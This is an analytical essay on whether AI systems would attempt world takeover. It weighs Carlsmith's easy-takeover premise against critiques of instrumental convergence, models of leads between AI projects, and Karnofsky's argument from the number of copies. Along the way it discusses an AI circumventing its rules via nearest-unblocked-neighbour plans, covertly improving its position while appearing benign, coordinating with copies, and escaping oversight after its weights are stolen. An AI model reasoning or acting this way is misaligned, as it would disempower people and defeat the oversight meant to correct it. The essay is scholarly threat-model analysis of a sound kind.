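Bostrom gives an example of how weak an AI's ambition could be and still lead to takeover. As Carlsmith remembers it from *Superintelligence*, an AI has the task of making at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one, and it makes spares in case it is mistaken. The task needs hardly any resources, but the AI can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, and more power would make it a little surer. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example is instructive because it shows how little effort or risk Bostrom imagines a takeover would involve.

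Suppose the AI cares only about the probability that its paperclip exists, and is already 99.99% sure that it does. A takeover could raise that probability to 100% at most. If people would respond to a failed attempt by switching the AI off and destroying the paperclip, then *B* is 0.9999, *T* is 1 and *F* is 0, so the AI needs a chance of success above 99.99%. More generally, it should attempt takeover only if its doubt that the paperclip exists is greater than the chance that the attempt will fail. Carlsmith says a 1% chance of losing the paperclip would make the plan less appealing. For an AI that can see the paperclip in front of it, even a risk of one in a thousand would probably be too much.

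The result changes if the AI expects people to shut it down but leave the paperclip in its drawer. The AI then loses nothing by failing, so *F* equals *B*, and even a slim chance of greater certainty is worth taking. A modest goal therefore makes an AI cautious only to the extent that failure would put the goal at risk.

The argument also depends on whether the extra checks help. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, a thousandth check still promotes the goal very slightly. Most people would say the job was finished long before then, and an AI that thought about its task the same way would have no reason to acquire the rest of the world's resources.

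### What matters when takeover is harder

An AI with a 60% chance of success would attempt a takeover in the example where a takeover is worth 1,000 and the benign option 100, but not in the example where a takeover is worth 101. To predict its behaviour, people would have to know roughly how much it wants what it would gain, how satisfied it already is, and what it expects to happen to it if it fails. They would also have to know its estimate of its chances, because an overconfident AI may attempt a takeover that is likely to fail. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that the AI's estimates are reasonably accurate.

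An AI's scruples matter more if it has only a few routes to takeover. In the classic argument, an AI with a firm rule against lying or killing will look for a plan that achieves the same result without quite breaking the rule, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. It might mislead people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of lying, or, if it may not kill, design another system without that rule. If there are hundreds of routes, the AI can probably find one that its rules don't forbid. But if every route requires breaking into data centres or deceiving people, fairly crude training against hacking and deception might be enough to prevent a takeover.

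Carlsmith went further in 2025, suggesting that developers with good control over an AI's inhibitions might be able to block most routes to takeover, even for a superintelligence. They could train it not to lie, manipulate, hack, take over, or do anything that the people present would disapprove of. Getting the AI to adopt these rules as people meant them would then be harder than thinking of the right rules. A useful AI also can't be too inhibited. For example, an AI that runs a company has to acquire money and influence for it, which it couldn't do if it disliked every kind of power.

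Even if an AI has many routes to takeover and is nearly certain to succeed by the best one, the classic argument can fail, because the AI may find that route unacceptable. Suppose an AI could win with 99% certainty by starting a war, or with a 60% chance by persuasion alone. If it is unwilling to start a war, its chance of success is 60%, and it has to consider the risk of failure again. The classic argument therefore needs at least one route that is both nearly certain to succeed and free of anything the AI strongly objects to. Having more routes makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

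If one system can't take over alone, each of its potential partners would also have to prefer takeover to its own benign alternative, and sharing the gains lowers *T* for each of them. Carlsmith adds that someone who predicts such a takeover must explain why the AIs would make a deal with one another rather than one that left some humans with real power. He thinks a version of the classic argument still works for a group of AIs if they can coordinate easily, win with near-certainty and choose among many methods. The premise is then about the group, so showing that no single AI could take over alone does not refute it.

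In the discussion under his 2024 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he did not know of "a very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that could not easily take over. He saw mostly a list of challenges, which grow more worrying as takeover gets easier. He also called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. For weaker AIs, then, the case for expecting a takeover attempt has to come from evidence about particular systems' goals and what those systems could get.

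### Whether the premise is strong enough

Even an AI that can take over easily may not want the world it would win, for example if that world is a nuclear wasteland. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises the further difficulty that an AI may care about several things at once. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make one paperclip. This person could make completely sure of the paperclip by taking over the world, but they would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. They would sensibly stay with their family and accept a small chance that the paperclip doesn't get made.

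An AI could escape this choice if it were strong enough to take over without giving up anything else it wanted. Carlsmith points out that this would expand the premise again. The expansion might be quite small for some AIs, since software can run in many places at once, and one copy could stay out of the takeover while thousands of others did the hacking.

However, more power does not help with every goal. An AI that wants people to keep governing themselves cannot achieve this by taking over, no matter how capable it is, because a takeover by definition permanently disempowers them. An AI that wants people's freely given trust has a similar problem. Even a stronger version of the premise would give AIs with such goals no reason to take over, so the argument also needs a claim about which goals AIs will have.

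The third step is the claim that *most* suitable motives favour takeover. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the reply that most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, yet cars work because engineers choose the arrangement. Likewise, it matters little what most possible motives would favour if developers can select among them well enough. Carlsmith regards whether they can as an open empirical question. If an AI can take over easily, developers have to avoid every set of motives that would lead it to try, though they do not have to find one perfect set.

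### Takeover or trade

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected in the same discussion that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth attempting. An AI that wants paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy enormous numbers of paperclips legally. A war of conquest would use up resources it could have spent on paperclips. Other powerful agents, including AIs with plans of their own, would have strong reason to resist, and a defeated AI might be shut down for good. Barnett therefore thinks that even an AI with no concern for human values would often do better to compromise. He expects any wars of conquest to be fought between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs.

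One commenter replied that Barnett was rejecting the premise that takeover would be easy, because an AI that could take over that easily would not face a ruinous war or much risk of losing one. Barnett denied this and argued that as takeover gets easier, the advantage of taking over may also shrink. An AI gains little by defeating people who are too weak to obstruct it, and it might calculate that taking over would leave it with one fewer paperclip overall.

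Barnett is right that these are separate questions. The easy-takeover premise is that *p* is close to 1 and that the AI would lose little in the fighting. It doesn't specify *B*, which would be close to *T* if lawful trade gave the AI nearly everything it wanted. But Barnett's argument also requires that trade would in fact do this. Suppose, for illustration, that trade would bring the AI 1% of the world's resources, and that a failed takeover would leave it with none. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, it should attempt takeover at any chance of success above 1%. If value grows only with the square root of its resources, the threshold rises to 10%. If 1% is already as much as it can use, it has no reason to try at all. Barnett's objection is therefore much weaker for an AI that would always rather have more than for one whose wants are easy to satisfy.

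A commenter more pessimistic than Carlsmith gave another reason to expect a low *B*. They thought a misaligned AI's values would have practically nothing in common with people's, and that people would be unable to convincingly commit to sharing the future with it, so the benign option would be worth almost nothing to the AI. If *B* is 1, *F* is 0 and *T* is 101, a chance of success above 1% is enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile for the AI.

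A lack of shared values does not by itself make *B* so low. People don't have to like paperclips to sell an AI some wire. The AI's prospects depend on whether people let it own things and use them for its own purposes, and on whether it expects them to keep doing so. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to wait for its savings to grow. The pessimistic commenter also worried that an AI might seem to have accepted a benign option while choosing plans that look harmless but steadily improve its position.

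Barnett also thought that the usual reasoning would wrongly predict violence between people. He does not fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that different values are enough to cause a war. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if takeover were easy, because none of the people he lives among could conquer the world with almost no effort or risk, and someone who does not seek power might well take it if they could get it that easily.

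Barnett's objection concerns only violent or unlawful takeovers, and he conceded that it does not address people voluntarily handing over control. In that case, the AI might gain power through the trade and compromise that he recommends to it.

### From useful power to sought power

Several philosophers have criticised instrumental convergence for a similar reason. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get and he might fail anyway. He distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it, and we can predict what the AI would do only from the second.

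The easy-takeover premise answers much of this criticism, since it implies that takeover would take little effort and carry almost no risk. But Gallow warns against assuming that an AI's costs must fall as its intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so claims about an AI's costs are also claims about its desires. His example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery, and so would a quick takeover, even one that was nearly certain to succeed.

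David Thorstad makes a different criticism, which the premise doesn't answer so easily. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

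Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He already assumes the robbery would succeed, so a higher chance of success makes no difference to him. A way of getting the money without doing anything he thought wrong might change his mind. Someone defending the premise can therefore answer Gallow's billionaire example by pointing to near-certain success, but has to answer Thorstad's example by pointing to the many ways an AI could take over.

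Thorstad thinks ordinary misalignment would not be enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An AI that valued people's tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow governments. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he notes that many examples come from very simple systems, and he thinks more capable ones with broader training are less likely to make such dramatic mistakes.

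He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model recognises those reasons, but not that it would act on them when pursuing a long project on its own.

Thorstad sets the requirement rather high when he says that AIs would have to be "utterly unconcerned with the consequences". An AI can care about people and still find a takeover worthwhile. If *B* is 100, *F* is 0 and *T* is 1,000, an aversion worth 50 raises the required chance of success only from 10% to about 10.5%. The aversion matters only relative to how much the AI would gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.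 Similar concern in an AI could well prevent extinction but might not prevent a takeover that left people alive and comfortable.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that collect rewards as they move between states. They compared the different ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states, and proved that keeping more options open is best under at least as many assignments as keeping fewer. In one example, an agent can shut down for ever, or enter one of two rooms and keep moving between the states there. Shutting down leaves the agent in a single state, so avoiding shutdown is best under most assignments.

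Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his critique, Thorstad (2024) objects that such models portray agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to appreciate any reason not to.

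Gallow uses a similar method to test Bostrom's claim, but reaches a less alarming result. He supposes that a superintelligent AI has randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources or ensuring its own survival as such. The bias against leaving things to chance seems to count against a risky takeover, but much less against one that was almost sure to succeed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. If that is correct, an AI might abandon a plan that takes years because its goals have changed.

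Random desires are also an odd model of an AI a company has trained for a purpose. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make this point against Gallow's negative results, and they advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. Training could make an AI much safer than one with random desires, or more dangerous if developers reward it for acquiring influence.

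In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is right in the original idea. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its goals, so he assigns utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this setting. But we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants, so the result may not help us predict what the agent will do. He finds the result more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

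The model's set-up suggests why. An option that leaves open everything another does, and more, can't be the worse choice for any goal. Absolute power is such an option, because an agent that had it could bring about any outcome in the model, including the one it liked best. Most real options, by contrast, open some possibilities and close others. A student who goes to medical school, for example, will be able to do things that a law student won't, and the reverse.

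Tarsney's result therefore fits Carlsmith's analysis fairly well. If we know only that an AI has goals, we can predict more about its behavior when takeover would give it almost complete control than when it could gain only limited power. But even complete control leaves some outcomes out of reach if an outcome includes how it came about. For example, an AI that took over by fraud could not make it true that it had never cheated anyone. If an AI cares about never having cheated anyone, we would need to know how much it cares before we could say whether it would attempt such a takeover.

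## Whether one system could get far enough ahead

To have a unilateral DSA, a single AI must be so far ahead that it would be nearly certain to take over even if everyone else opposed it, including governments, companies and other AIs. Being better than the second-best AI is not enough. If strength simply added up, ten rivals each half as strong as the leader would together be five times as strong as the leader.

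How far ahead one system could get depends largely on the speed of takeoff, AI's transition from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a fast takeoff within one project. Their critics expect many projects to advance together, with none very far ahead of the rest.

### The lag between leader and follower

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a slow takeoff is the least likely. Nations have often acquired the same major weapons years or even decades apart, and he expects similar lags between AI projects.

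Suppose the second project is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence while its rival still has roughly human-level AI. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival will reach each stage only six months after the leader. Bostrom concludes that unless the projects join forces beforehand, one of them will probably go through the takeoff alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage at some point.

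Bostrom expects takeoff to be quick because of what he calls the crossover, the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group on his book, outlines his argument that AI would get from there to superintelligence within minutes to years. One participant added that researchers who invent a new AI technique often have access to far more hardware than they need to run it, so a successful project could expand at once. But rivals with their own hardware could do the same if they learned the technique. KatjaGrace pointed out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

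The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this question at length with Yudkowsky, expected AI to improve through many small innovations spread across an economy in which firms buy, sell and copy one another's work. On this view, one project could not outgrow all the others, just as one town could not have industrialised without the rest of the country. A project with 0.01% of the world's output would have to double about 13 times to match everyone else. To do that in a year, it would have to double about every four weeks, while the world economy takes about 15 years to double.

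KatjaGrace's group discussed a similar estimate, that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another member thought the requirement was too strict, because a project could steal wealth or gain control of a few armies without producing half the world's output. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

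He did allow for one kind of sudden jump. If people abruptly discovered that AI research mattered far more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% of the resources that mattered. Without very fast changes of this kind, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why the pace matters so much. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every *d* months, and a follower is on the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. For a lead of four months:

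| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND study of competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites figures from Eth and Davidson that we can put into this formula. Sytsma defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can. According to Eth and Davidson, recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.6 times as much computing power. They think automating AI research might plausibly make software improve three to six times faster, which would cut the doubling time to one to two months. The same lead would then be equivalent to having 4 to 16 times as much computing power.

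However, the power that the ratio gives the leader depends on what has doubled. Sixteen times the effective computing power, for example, might make an AI only a little better at persuading people, and would not give it any extra factories or soldiers. The ratio also compares the leader with only one of its possible opponents.

Even a large advantage in power may not be enough to get one's way. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to impose the government it wanted. The imbalance is even greater on North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, where at most a few hundred people with stone-age technology have violently resisted attempts to establish contact.

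These examples are weaker evidence about AI than about states. Any modern navy could quickly conquer North Sentinel if it were willing to kill the inhabitants, but nobody has much to gain by it. Mateusz asks whether a country could dominate the world without doing unacceptable moral harm, and accepts that an AI might be able to take over even if no country could use it to dominate the world in that way. So the ratio an AI needs depends partly on what it is willing to do. An AI that would do anything to win could manage with a smaller lead than one that wanted a peaceful and willing population.

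### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow route

Even if progress is gradual, one project might get far enough ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued for this possibility in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He started from Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he thought, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a DSA.

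He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He measured military strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, and estimated that the strongest country had several times been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years before. A 400-point gap corresponds to a 91% chance of winning, and a 99% chance requires a gap of about 800 points. If his estimate is right, a 30-year lead, or its equivalent under faster progress, might give a very good chance of taking over but could still fall short of the near-certainty in the easy-takeover premise.

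Kokotajlo also answered the objection that one project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, and can pull away from the second-best project even if the others together discover far more.

To get far enough ahead, the leader has to keep its secrets for a few years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to be only slightly more common than when he wrote, because projects would still consist of people working in ordinary companies and governments. He was not especially confident in this forecast. He also did not expect the leader to have to sell its discoveries to survive, noting that DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

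In the scenario he described, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition, and the best one's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make it only 5 to 50 years. Five years is well short of the 30 his argument requires.

Weaker projects could also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, since AI research depended more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would simply be another project, which might gain a DSA of its own. This is a reasonable answer to whether *some* project could get far enough ahead, but an AI in the original leading project would then face a stronger opponent.

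### The flaw he found

A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leading project has 30 secret ideas, and its nearest rival gains 10 ideas a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If everyone then begins to make discoveries ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

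Kokotajlo compares AI projects to two identical cars accelerating one after the other onto a motorway. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The lead in distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks sharply.

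The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) can lead to the same mistake. A four-month lead gives a capability ratio of 16 when the doubling time is one month, but only if the lead is still four months long by then. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, from four months when capability doubles every year to ten days when it doubles every month, the ratio stays at 1.26. Faster progress therefore turns a small lead into a large one only if the leader is also responsible for much of its own progress.

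Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely projects share progress, the less likely a DSA becomes. He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would be enough if a project could keep it, and that such leads were fairly common. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a DSA. He didn't derive the 30% from his model, but a corporation's share of research is more useful to watch than the number of months between two product releases.

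One reader suggested that technology might speed up much more than spying and leaking do, which would make it easier to accumulate secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, though he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He said a DSA was "probably" more likely this time than during earlier periods of rapid progress.

Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined AIs taking over their company, which would then take over the US government rather than fight it, through lobbying and activism aided by new technology, and perhaps some skulduggery.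 An AI in that position would be using the resources the United States already had, so it would not need to outproduce the country.

### Why leads are hard to keep

Even a project that does most of its own research has to stop others from taking the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss this in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues against countries racing to build AGI first. They think supporters of a race imagine a level of capability at which AI gives its owner a DSA over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level below, but there may be no such level. AI at level 30 might be enough to dominate rivals at level 15, yet give little advantage over those at level 29.

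If so, the leader would have to stay many steps ahead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that it could. They cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers (distillation), which requires only ordinary paid access to the model. Ding and Dafoe argue from the history of other technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, which depends on large numbers of weapons. Weapons such as drones have to be built in factories, however good their design.

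The quickest way to catch up with the leader is to steal its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could withstand the most determined attacks by the best-resourced states. They think it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the model, and AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers. But until then, a state could erase much of a rival's lead in one operation. If theft failed, it could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

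Stealing an AI's weights does more to narrow the gap between countries than the gap between the AI and its opponents. If a second government steals the weights of an AI that secretly wants to take over, the first country loses its lead, but the AI now runs in two places, and both copies may have the same goals. The theft would weaken the AI's position only if the second government could make its copy work against the original, or learned enough from it to build better defences. A rival that develops its own AI by different methods is a more reliable check on the first AI.

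Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could let the leader advance many levels before anyone caught up. They reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no country would have a DSA. This is a good argument against racing for national advantage, but it doesn't count against the easy-takeover premise, because if the leading country loses control of an AI that is fifteen levels ahead, the AI itself may have the DSA.

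They also observed in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and that developers were releasing the weights of many frontier models for anyone to download. They took this as evidence that no real race to AGI was under way. It was also evidence that companies were getting much of their progress from a common pool, and Kokotajlo expects a leader's advantage to shrink when that is the case. This could change if the leading companies became as secretive as he imagined.

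### Temporary and self-reinforcing leads

Sytsma's study adds the possibility that a lead causes its own growth. He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, a head start that lasts for a limited time, from what he calls a decisive economic advantage, in which an economy's lead itself widens the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

His model has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. In its simplest version, let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it. Once the head start is over, the gaps change at the rates

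d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bz* and d*z*/d*t* = *cx* + *ez*.

Here *b* measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and *c* measures how much more the bloc uses its AI when the AI gets better. Both *a* and *e* are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14 for *a* would halve the quality gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. Both gaps eventually disappear if *a* + *e* is negative and *ae* is greater than *bc*.

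The second condition means that a lead can grow even when AI does not directly speed up its own improvement. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *e* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. Then *ae* is 0.0625 and *bc* is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, *a* and *e* are both −0.2, and *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Then *ae* is 0.04 and *bc* is 0.81, so the leader pulls away. The full model also includes computer hardware, which can hold a leader back for a time but may later protect its lead if the leader invests its extra income in capacity that the follower can't afford.

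Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower eventually caught up in 20% to 24% of them, depending on the settings. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the head start hardly affected whether the follower caught up, but a longer one made a very large gap more likely. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%.

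These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not estimates of what will probably happen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*, meaning that better AI directly sped up the development of still better AI. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range between −0.30 and 0.50, so nearly two-thirds of his simulations had this feedback from the start. He based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's figures, assuming that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress would affect the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after others had copied what they could. He chose the half and the quarter for simplicity. If rivals copied nearly everything, or if returns to AI research diminished quickly enough, *a* could be negative and most of the extreme results would disappear.

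The simulations are more informative about timing. Even with the direct feedback, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, far slower than the takeoff Bostrom considers likely. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research once the gap reached five-fold. The strongest version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without the direct feedback but in only 12% with it. If AI progress does speed up further AI research, rivals would have to act early.

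A post summarising the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that more efficient training, such as that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can close the gap between countries in the quality of their models without closing the gap in how widely they use them or how many data centres they have. Counting the months between the best model and its nearest rival could therefore understate the leader's advantage.

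Sytsma does not claim that economic dominance would let a country coerce others, and his model assumes that people remain in control of their AIs. The lead belongs to a whole economy, so one AI would have to gain control of that economy before the lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage, as in Kokotajlo's story of the company and the government.

### The AIs that came before

An AI could also face opposition inside its own project because, as Carlsmith points out, its predecessors may have been strengthening the company's security against it. Even a large lead over other companies would not remove this obstacle, which depends on how far the new system is ahead of its predecessors and how much security work they had time to do.

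Both depend on the speed of takeoff. If capability doubles every year, a system six months older than its successor is about 70% as capable. If capability doubles every month, it is only one sixty-fourth as capable, and its developer had only a few weeks to use each generation before the next replaced it. This helps explain why Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", though far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a DSA after a very fast takeoff.

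Carlsmith expects that people would need an enormous amount of highly skilled work to restrict what a superintelligence could do, and that much of it would have to come from AIs nearly as capable. Not all of those AIs would need to be dangerous themselves. An AI can look for backdoors in code, or judge whether a proposed action is suspicious, without having goals that extend beyond the next few minutes. In some fields, defence may also be easier than attack, so weaker AIs could hold off a stronger one. Even so, he thinks it will be much harder to keep several AIs from being able to take over together than to keep any one of them from gaining a DSA.

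## Takeover by systems short of superintelligence

People who worry about takeover are interested in superintelligence mainly because a superintelligence would, by assumption, have every ability that a takeover requires. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers an AI that has only those abilities. Such an AI might be able to take over the world even if it were very bad at law, poetry and running a household.

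At least four kinds of system could replace superintelligence in the argument. Each substitution keeps some of the claims in the easy-takeover premise and weakens others.

| System | One is enough | Success is nearly certain | Many routes | The prize is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI better than humans at everything | Only with a large lead or many copies | Depends on its lead and on the world's defences | Yes | Probably |
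| One AI far ahead in a few decisive fields | Possibly | Only while those fields are poorly defended | No | Doubtful if it wins by destruction |
| Very many copies of a human-level AI | Depends on whether copies count as one AI | Not at first, but more likely as numbers grow | Yes, though all need secure computers | Probably, if the copies share goals |
| AIs to which people have given power | Rarely | Yes, once people cannot take the power back | Few, but few are needed | Yes, since the world is intact |

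An AI that is only slightly better than humans at everything is not a superintelligence. It could still use the full range of human methods, so the claim that there are many routes to takeover still holds. But as Carlsmith points out, no human today could take over the world without help from other humans. A slightly cleverer human probably couldn't either, so the AI would need something more, such as great speed, a huge number of copies or a long lead over its rivals.

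### Strength in a few fields

Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the abilities an AI would need for a takeover, and focuses on three that could do enormous damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The longer work he was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. An AI would have to be superhuman only in the abilities a takeover requires, which answers the common criticism that intelligence has many dimensions and an AI is unlikely to be superhuman in all of them.

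How capable an AI system must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on everyone else's defences. Sometimes it needs no superhuman skill, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

Sotala also proposes a lower bar than a DSA, the *major strategic advantage*. An AI has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI could meet this bar even if it could not rule anything afterwards. One reason to study such AIs is that one might attempt a takeover too early and fail, but kill hundreds of millions of people in the process. The damage could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to cooperate, leaving people less able to cope with the next AI that got out of control.

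A major strategic advantage is therefore a good measure of danger, but it implies none of the easy-takeover premise's four claims, so it is a poor substitute for that premise. An AI whose only great strength is biology has few routes to takeover, and people know what to defend against. Its best route probably involves killing, so an aversion to killing might be enough to stop it. To gain lasting control of the world, it would need help or would have to use its strength in biology to acquire other strengths, as Bostrom suggests.

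### The argument from numbers

Human-level AIs might take over because there are so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He sets aside the question of motive and assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity.

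Developing an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky draws his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to forecast AI. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation that went into training would then run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Equivalently, it would run 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

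Today's language models allow a rough check on the first figure. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having it write one, so the computation used in training would be enough to write about three times as many tokens as the model learned from. Suppose a model learns from 20 trillion tokens, roughly the scale developers have reported for some openly released models, and a copy doing a person's job writes ten tokens a second without a break. Each copy writes about 315 million tokens a year, so the training computation would support about 190,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is about 1,700 times larger.

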